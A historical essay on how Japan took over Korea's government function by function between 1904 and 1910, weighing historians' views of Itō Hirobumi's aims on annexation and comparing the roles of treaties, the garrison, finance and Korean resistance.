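Moriyama Shigenori holds that Itō at first wanted Korea to govern itself under Japanese protection. After the 1907 agreement, Itō pursued this through courts, banks, schools and industry, and he turned to annexation only when his policy came under attack and foreign interference seemed possible. In Nikai's summary, annexation was Itō's last resort. But in an earlier book that Lone cites, Moriyama wrote that Itō and other leaders saw annexation as *kyūkyoku no mokuhyō*. Lone translates this as "an extreme goal", but it can also mean "an ultimate goal", which would suggest that they were working towards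 annexation rather than trying to avoid it.

Unno Fukuju, who also defended the form of the treaties, thinks Itō was moving gradually towards annexation. Itō expected Koreans to get used to modernisation under Japanese direction and eventually accept the status of a self-governing colony. He would then annex the country once the other powers agreed. Unno calls Itō a colonialist, but one who valued cooperation with other powers, unlike the military men who led Japan later.

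Ogawara Hiroyuki objects to this contrast because it makes Itō's policy look like a kinder alternative to annexation. He argues that the 1907 agreement set up a transitional system that Itō meant to lead to a self-governing colony. He sees Itō's gradual methods and the military rule after 1910 as different means to the same end.

Two other Japanese historians are more favourable to Itō. Takii Kazuhiro describes him as a statesman who wanted to bring modern knowledge and institutions to Korea but failed because he was too much of an intellectual to understand Korean nationalism. The biographer Itō Yukio argues that until at least May 1907 the Resident-General planned to govern Korea without annexing it, putting Japan's interests first but taking some account of Korea's. He thinks it is more useful to ask how, when and in what form Itō Hirobumi chose annexation than whether he was an annexationist.

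Kubo thinks Takii is too generous to Itō. She points out that under Itō Korea lost its internal government and its army as well as its diplomacy, so it makes little sense to say he was civilising the country. She sees him in Korea as above all a Japanese politician. Some historians say he wanted a milder or slower annexation, and Kubo reports that Koreans usually reply that Korea would have disappeared all the same.

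### What Itō said about annexation

Itō's statements varied with his audience, as the examples in Kubo's study show.

| Date | Audience | Itō's position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 1906 | His political party in Tokyo | Japan had no intention of invading Korea |
| 12 July 1906 | Korean ministers | Japan could easily absorb Korea but preferred a strong ally |
| 13 April 1907 | Japan's foreign minister | Japan should get Russia's consent to annexation in advance |
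| 29 July 1907 | Journalists in Seoul | Japan had no need to annex Korea |
| 10 April 1909 | Katsura and Komura | He agreed to annexation |

In July 1906 Itō gave the Korean ministers a practical reason for leaving their state in existence: governing Korea directly would be expensive for Japan. At the next meeting Yi Ji-yong, the interior minister, asked whether he could tell local officials and the newspapers that the Resident-General did not intend a merger at present. Itō said he could. Kubo thinks the ministers feared that Itō might announce such an intention at any time.

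Yi Wan-yong drew some comfort from Itō's position. When his new cabinet met Itō in May 1907, he gave three reasons for working with Japan. One was that Japan was strong enough to annex Korea but had not, so a cooperative Korea could build up its own strength without fear. Yi did not know that in April Itō had advised Tokyo to get Russia's agreement to annexation.

That advice came during the talks on the Russo-Japanese convention of 1907. Motono, the Japanese minister in St Petersburg, suggested telling the Russians plainly that "further development" of Japan's relations with Korea included annexation. Hayashi Tadasu, the foreign minister, thought it was too early to tell any country this and asked Itō for his opinion. Itō agreed with Motono. He wanted Japan and Russia to exchange notes defining the phrase, and he warned that annexation would become harder every year if Korea went on as it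 was. On 16 April the cabinet decided not to raise the matter until it was sure of Russia's answer. Itō accepted this but said he regretted leaving the Korean question unsettled while Christianity and anti-Japanese feeling were spreading there.

Itō Yukio reads the telegram as a sign that the slow progress of reform had shaken the Resident-General, Itō Hirobumi, who was considering annexation but had not adopted it as his aim. He adds that Hirobumi may have raised annexation to restrain the Foreign Ministry and the armed forces, which wanted all of Manchuria as a Japanese sphere. Kubo thinks Hirobumi mainly wanted to shut Russia out of Korea permanently and was prepared to annex the country if he had to.

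Either reading is possible, but the telegram counts somewhat against the claim that, until at least May 1907, Itō planned to rule Korea without annexing it. He would not have worried that annexation was becoming harder unless he wanted Japan to be able to carry it out. But he did not propose a date for annexation or ask the cabinet to adopt it as policy.

The leaders in Tokyo went further that July. While settling Itō's instructions after the Hague mission, everyone present agreed that Japan should resolve on annexation if Emperor Gojong refused a new agreement. The vote is strong evidence that they had seriously considered annexation before 1909. It is also evidence against a fixed plan, because if they had already decided on annexation, they would have had no need to make it depend on Gojong's answer. Yi Wan-yong signed the agreement, and the leaders did not act on the vote.

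Five days after the signing, Itō told journalists in Seoul that annexation would be "very troublesome" and that Korea needed self-government. He added that Korea could not govern itself soundly without Japan's guidance. Earlier in the speech he had said that Japan was the first to recognise Korea's independence, and that Korea could not object if Japan withdrew that recognition on the grounds that Korea was unable to stand alone. Even in public, he did not promise that the Korean state would survive. The next day Russia signed the convention, which still left "further development" undefined.

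Kubo argues that Itō's position obliged him to deny any plan for annexation until the government was about to act. If so, his denials are poor evidence of what he wanted. His private letters from 1906 are more helpful. In April he wrote to Yamagata about police, schools, roads and the loan, and said his plans were progressing steadily. Yamagata had no objection to Japanese expansion, so Itō had little reason to hide an annexation plan from him, and the passages Kubo quotes do not mention one. On 1 July Itō wrote to his son-in-law, Suematsu Kenchō, that the Korean ministers still trusted him but that reform was slow.

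In a private note that probably dates from that November, Itō wrote that everything he had undertaken in Korea was meant to revive its people. In the same note he proposed sending Pak Je-sun, then prime minister, and the most influential opponents of Japan out of the country. He seems to have believed in his reforms, but he had no intention of letting Koreans reject them.

The evidence as a whole supports a middle position. Japan's leaders wanted lasting control of Korea from May 1904 but chose annexation as the means only later. By the summer of 1907 both Itō and the government accepted annexation as a possible way to secure that control, and in 1909 they adopted it. Notes that Wu Junwei prepared for a reading group in Taiwan quote the cabinet of 1909 as calling annexation the "most certain method" of establishing Japan's power on the peninsula.

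### Why 1910

There is little sign that anyone had chosen 1910 in advance. In the winter of 1907–08, Japan agreed to lend the Korean government more than 19 million yen, without interest or a repayment date, in installments until March 1913. The installments averaged about 3.5 million yen a year, nearly half of Korea's 1906 budget. A cabinet that expected to abolish the Korean government in 1910 would probably not have arranged to lend it money for another three years. The loan is not conclusive evidence, since Japan would have had to pay for Korea's administration in any case.

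Ku Daeyeol, in *Politics of Annexation*, asks why a country supposedly bent on annexation waited so long. Japan had Korea almost completely under its control in 1895 and occupied it with the powers' approval in 1905, but did not annex it either time. He concludes that diplomatic conditions mattered most, and considers the Righteous Armies militarily insignificant. Moriyama similarly thinks Japan stopped short of annexation in July 1907 mainly because Russia had not agreed to it.

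Katayama notes that the great powers regarded the Korean question as solved once Korea became a protectorate. This does little to weaken Ku's argument, because the powers had accepted only a protectorate, and the cabinet's caution in April 1907 shows that it did not assume they would accept annexation too. Diplomacy explains the delay between the decision of July 1909 and the treaty of August 1910 very well, but it explains the decision itself less well, because the second convention with Russia was still a year away.

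The guerrilla war explains the decision better. The insurgents could not defeat the Japanese army, as Ku says, but they stalled Itō's reforms. In the autumn of 1907 Itō doubted that the Korean government would collect the taxes it had budgeted for. In 1908 the authorities paid relief for 1,259 Korean civilians killed and 6,681 houses burned. By 1909 it was hard to believe that indirect rule was cheap or that Koreans would come to accept Japanese protection gladly.

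Two Korean historians therefore date Itō's change of mind to before his talk with Katsura and Komura in April 1909. Pang Kwang-sŏk holds that Itō always accepted that Japan might annex Korea, which Pang calls the usual view among Korean scholars, and that resistance moved Itō towards annexation from the second half of 1907. Yi Sŏng-hwan argues that Korean nationalism and a fear of foreign intervention caused a change from protection to colonisation around the time of the 1907 agreement. Both explanations fit the telegram of April 1907 better than a sudden change of mind in 1909 would.

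### The kind of annexation

The evidence about the form of Japanese rule Itō wanted is much harder to interpret. Ogawara's case rests partly on the reform of the courts and the use of Emperor Sunjong to win over the public, since both implied that Korea would keep its own institutions. But the same facts also fit Moriyama's case, because a long protectorate and a self-governing colony would both have needed a Korean emperor, courts and cabinet under Japanese direction. Itō's remark that Korea needed self-government is also ambiguous, because he did not say whether Korea would govern itself as a separate state or as part of the empire.

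If Itō did want a self-governing colony, he does not seem to have insisted on it when Katsura and Komura came to him in April 1909. The cabinet then left the method of annexation open, so military rule under Terauchi was not part of a detailed plan made in 1905 or even in 1909.

Kubo also rejects the view of some Japanese historians that Itō's assassination brought annexation forward by leaving the matter to men who wanted it quickly. The cabinet had decided on annexation, with his agreement, more than three months before he died. His death may even have slowed the diplomacy with Russia. It could have affected the form of annexation more than the date, because the government lost its most senior advocate of civilian rule in Korea before deciding how to govern the colony.

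## What the seven transfers had in common and where they differed

Japan took over the Korean government one function at a time, and until August 1910 it always left in place a Korean state that could sign the next agreement. The table compares the seven transfers, and its second column shows what Japan already held in Korea when each one began.

| Transfer | Already held | Text relied on | Occasion | Korean signatory | Resistance | What it made possible |
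|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and communications, 1904–05 | Troops in Seoul; the right to give advice | Agreements of August 1904 and April 1905 | War with Russia | The foreign minister or his deputy | Mass campaign against the wasteland scheme; cut telegraph lines | Supervision of the budget; control of messages |
| Foreign affairs, November 1905 | The above, and martial law | 1905 treaty | Victory over Russia; consent of the powers | Pak Je-sun | Prime minister's refusal; petitions and suicides | The Resident-General's post; closure of the legations |
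| The cabinet's business, 1906–07 | The above, and a civilian in command of the garrison | A Japanese ordinance; the advice clause of 1904 | Opening of the Residency-General | None | Gojong's letters abroad; the debt campaign; early Righteous Armies | A say in who became prime minister |
| The throne and lawmaking, July 1907 | The above, and the palace gates | 1905 treaty, as grounds for a threat; then the 1907 agreement | The Hague mission | Yi Wan-yong | Riots in Seoul | A veto over laws; Japanese vice-ministers |
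| The army, August 1907 | The above | Unpublished memorandum; Sunjong's edict | Change of emperor; soldiers' part in the riots | Yi Wan-yong | Mutiny, then guerrilla war | A government with almost no troops of its own |
| Police, courts and prisons, 1905–10 | Wartime policing by the garrison; later, the vice-ministers | 1907 agreement; memoranda of July 1909 and June 1910 | Insurgency; foreign consular courts | Yi Wan-yong and Pak Je-sun | Three ministers' opposition in 1909 | Control of the streets during annexation |
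| Sovereignty, August 1910 | Nearly every function | Treaty of annexation | New agreement with Russia | Yi Wan-yong | One minister, kept from the meeting | The end of the Korean state |

Either Pak Je-sun or Yi Wan-yong signed each of the five main agreements for Korea from November 1905 on. After the first, the Resident-General always signed for Japan, so Japan's negotiator was enlarging his own office each time. By 1907 the Resident-General also had a large say in who negotiated for Korea.

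Japan needed a Korean signatory because only a state could make these agreements, and Korea was still legally a state. Nishi and colleagues extend this point by drawing on Paul Heilborn, the German jurist who compared protectorates to guardianship. Heilborn held that a protector acts in the weaker state's name, whereas a suzerain signs in its own name because the country under it is only a self-governing region. By this reasoning, Korea had to be independent before it could transfer anything, so Japan's early insistence on Korean independence was a necessary first step. This legal argument was made after the event and does not show what Japan intended in 1876.

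### Clauses, ordinances and end dates

The February 1904 Protocol leaves much to "the circumstances". In the English text of "The World and Japan" Database's *Protocol between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904), Japan was to take whatever measures the circumstances required, could occupy strategic places when they required it, and would arrange the details with Korea as they might require. The two governments did not settle who would judge the circumstances, and the wording remained after the war for which they had agreed it ended.

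Vague wording was most useful to Japan when no agreement clearly granted the power it wanted. Japan relied on such wording for the garrison's policing from 1904 and for Itō's direction of the cabinet from March 1906 to July 1907. In both cases Japan exercised the power first and obtained an agreement for it later. It did much the same with the courts. Six months before the 1907 agreement, Itō told the courts' Japanese staff to take real control.

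The largest transfers, however, were made in explicit terms. The 1905 treaty and the memorandum of July 1907 stated clearly what Japan would take. In "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Regarding the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), Japan assumes "the entire government and administration of Korea". Japan would not have gone to such trouble to get new signatures if it could have stretched the Protocol to cover all this.

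Japan's power to write the rules of its own office mattered mainly for the cabinet's business. In *Organization System for Resident General's Office and Directors Agency*, Katsura (1905) submitted the draft statute to the emperor on 18 December, a month after the treaty. Under Article 2, the Resident-General would report to the emperor on diplomacy through the foreign minister and then the prime minister, but on "other affairs" through the prime minister alone, so the cabinet was already providing for work outside diplomacy. Article 3 also let the Resident-General supervise any Korean administration that concerned foreigners, a wide field in a country with open ports, foreign mines and consular courts.

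All of this was public. By April 1907 the *American Journal of International Law* had printed the finished statute in English in its *Official Documents*, right after the text of the 1905 treaty. A foreign lawyer could compare the two and see how far Japan had gone beyond diplomacy.

Japan could enlarge its own offices by ordinance, but an ordinance was a weak basis for commanding Korean officials. Japan still obtained a Korean memorandum before it put the Korean police under the gendarmerie in 1910. Ordinances played no comparable part in the transfers of finance, foreign affairs or the army.

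Japanese ordinances became important again once there was no Korean state to consult. An ordinance of 1910, printed by the U.S. Office of the Historian, created a governor-general to command the army and navy and control all government affairs in the colony. Japan had created the post of Resident-General "primarily" for diplomatic affairs less than five years earlier, but its holder was now to act as governor-general for the time being, and his offices were to stay as they were.

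Japan agreed to conditions for ending the transfers of communications, foreign affairs, the courts and the police. The communications agreement was the fairest of the four because it set a measurable condition, a surplus in Korea's finances, and provided for the two governments to consult. The other three agreements gave no test for whether their conditions had been met, so in practice only Japan could declare that they had.

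These conditions probably made agreements easier to sign. Gojong had asked for a time limit in 1905, and a minister who accepted one could tell himself that the loss was temporary. But the conditions do not explain why Japan's control grew. The 1907 agreement had no end date, and Japan took over lawmaking and disbanded the army faster than it took over the police.

Britain had also left Japan to judge what measures to take in Korea. The alliance agreement of August 1905, in the text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1905), allowed Japan to take such measures there "as she may deem proper and necessary" to protect and advance its interests. Korea did not sign the agreement, which set no condition for ending Japanese control.

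### Resistance and Japanese staff

To obtain a new agreement, Japan twice accused Korea of breaking an existing one. In November 1905, Itō charged that Korea had not kept the agreement on consultation, but this did no more than help silence one minister. His later charge over the Hague mission led to Gojong's removal from the throne.

In other cases, Japan treated resistance as disorder. This was more convenient than accusing Korea of breaking its agreements, because Korea could not answer the charge by showing that it had kept them. In the proclamation of August 1910, as given in UCLA's *Treaty of Annexation* (1910), Japan blamed the disorder on Korea's "existing system of government", although that system was largely Japan's by then.

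The army is the hardest case to judge. Tokyo's instructions of 12 July 1907 called for a Japanese minister of war, which implied that Korea would keep an army. The riots in Seoul a week later may well have persuaded Itō that the army was too dangerous to keep.

Resistance does little to explain the transfers of finance and the courts. Japan could cite Korea's bad coinage as a reason for the first and the foreign consular courts as a reason for the second, and both were real problems.

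Japanese staff inside Korean offices were most important in finance, the police and the courts, and after July 1907 in every ministry. They made Korean consent less necessary from day to day, and they made annexation easier to carry out because most senior Japanese officials kept their posts. But this method needed a great many people, and in 1905 the police advisers complained that outside the capital there might as well have been no police.

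Japanese staff played little part in foreign affairs. Korea's diplomatic adviser was an American, and Japan closed Korea's legations instead of filling them with Japanese. At court, Itō relied on policemen at the gates. The army was the only one of these institutions that Japan abolished almost entirely instead of taking over. A Japanese vice-minister could control a ministry through its paperwork, but several thousand armed men were harder to control that way, and Japan already had a garrison to do their work.

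### Diplomacy, the garrison or the finances

Japan had troops in Seoul and a financial adviser in the Korean government at least a year before it controlled Korea's diplomacy, although the Japanese cabinet planned for defence, finances and foreign relations as a package in May 1904. Short histories differ on what gave Japan its hold over Korea. The National Diet Library mentions the right to station troops and the gradual loss of Korea's independent diplomacy. *Colonial Korea*, a Samurai Archives wiki article, describes the protectorate as Japanese responsibility for foreign relations, defence and finances together.

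This order is a serious objection to the idea that control of foreign affairs made everything else possible. Japan already had the means to force the 1905 treaty on Korea before it was signed. Japan also relied on the garrison for most of what followed. Its soldiers surrounded the palace in 1905, disarmed the Korean army in 1907 and fought the insurgents afterwards.

Some Japanese officers thought from the beginning that the army should run all of Korea. About a week after the war began, Ijichi Kōsuke, the military attaché in Seoul, proposed a government-general under a general, with departments for Korea's diplomacy, army, transport and internal affairs. Saitō Rikisaburō, the garrison's first chief of staff, wrote that civil officials could not fully control Korea, where he thought only coercion worked.

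Japan's experience in 1894–96 is the best evidence that a garrison and a loan could give it influence in Korea but could not make that influence last while Gojong had another power to turn to. Japan had troops in Seoul, and the Korean cabinet owed its position to them. It had also made Korea a large loan and had an adviser in the Korean police. When Gojong fled to the Russian legation in February 1896, the cabinet fell, and the police adviser lost his post the same month, barely a year after he had started.

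*Politics of Annexation* attributes the difference to changes in the other powers' positions. In 1895 Britain and Russia, though rivals, both wanted an independent Korea, each for its own reasons. By the autumn of 1905 Russia had lost its war with Japan, and Britain had accepted Japanese control of Korea. These changes came before the treaty of November 1905 gave Japan control of Korean diplomacy, so that control cannot have caused them.

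There is less evidence that Japan's control of Korean finances helped it secure the transfers than that its garrison did. According to Lone, British policy makers thought economic ties a better means of control than costly military rule. They were also fortunate that the peoples they dealt with were often divided and doubted that they could resist. Koreans were also divided, but most were hostile to Japan. Supervising the Korean budget did help Japan fund the rest of its programme; for example, the Korean government paid for the gendarmerie's auxiliaries. But there is no sign that Japan won any of the later agreements by threatening to withhold money, and it eventually lent Korea millions of yen without interest.

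It is unclear how much Korea lost when it could no longer appeal to other governments, since its own diplomats had not prevented the first transfers. Japan took care to reassure the other powers. In 1904 Griscom reported from the American legation in Tokyo, in *Mr. Griscom to Mr. Hay*, that Komura had given him a copy of the August agreement on advisers and promised that it would not affect Korea's existing treaties, foreigners' concessions or their future "legitimate enterprises". Griscom added that Megata, the new financial adviser, was a Harvard graduate. Washington had the text nearly three years before Japan published it on 25 July 1907, according to the publication date in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904).

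The European powers were also settling their own quarrels. Han notes that France, Russia's ally, and Britain, Japan's ally, reached their entente in April 1904 to avoid being drawn into the war in East Asia. A Korean appeal in 1906 would probably have failed even if Korea had had a full set of legations.

The 1905 treaty still changed a good deal. It created the post of Resident-General, without which Itō would have had no standing in Seoul to call the ministers together. It also made Gojong's diplomacy a breach of treaty, which gave Itō grounds for threatening war in 1907. When the legations closed, Gojong lost the kind of refuge he had used in 1896.

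The later transfers depended on the treaty to different degrees. Without it, Itō could hardly have taken over the cabinet's business or removed Gojong as he did. The transfer of the police depended on it much less, because the garrison had been doing police work since 1904 and Japan had installed a police adviser nine months before the treaty. Annexation required more than control of Korean diplomacy, because Japan still had to come to terms with Russia.

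The thesis therefore holds only in a limited form. The garrison gave Japan the power to act, control of foreign affairs gave it a civilian office in Seoul through which to use that power, and the consent of the other governments let it keep what it took. If Japan had settled in 1905 for a veto over Korea's treaties, as Taft had suggested, it would still have had Megata, the police advisers and the garrison in Korea, and it might well have taken over the ministries anyway. But it would have done so more openly through the army, as Ijichi had wanted, and the Korean envoys at The Hague would have been harder to turn away.

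### Where Japan had to wait

Japan returned none of the seven functions to Korea, but several of its plans stalled. The wasteland scheme of 1904 was the only large demand that Japan dropped because Koreans refused it. The court, the ministers and the public never again acted together to withhold a signature that Japan needed.

Most of the other failures were in the countryside. In October 1906 the Residency-General tried to build up the townships, the lowest level of government, around large landowners friendly to Japan. Few local leaders wanted to head a township, partly because the Righteous Armies often demanded money from those who did. The village self-defence groups of 1907–08 also failed.

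In Seoul, Japan needed the agreement of one minister, or at most a cabinet, and could pressure them in a single evening. But it also needed thousands of Koreans in the villages to collect taxes, keep order and pass on instructions, and it could not get their cooperation by treaty. Itō responded by letting the gendarmerie expand, which reversed his earlier policy.

Japan also came close to delaying annexation for years. By one account, when Itō resigned in June 1909, he, Katsura and Sone secretly agreed to watch developments in Korea for another seven or eight years. Sone, the new Resident-General, took this agreement seriously and wanted Koreans to accept assimilation first, which would have required the cooperation that Itō had failed to win. In December, with pressure for a merger growing in Tokyo, he complained to his son that anyone could unite the two countries by military means "just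 by changing the name on the doorplate". Eight months later, Terauchi obtained Yi Wan-yong's signature on the annexation treaty.
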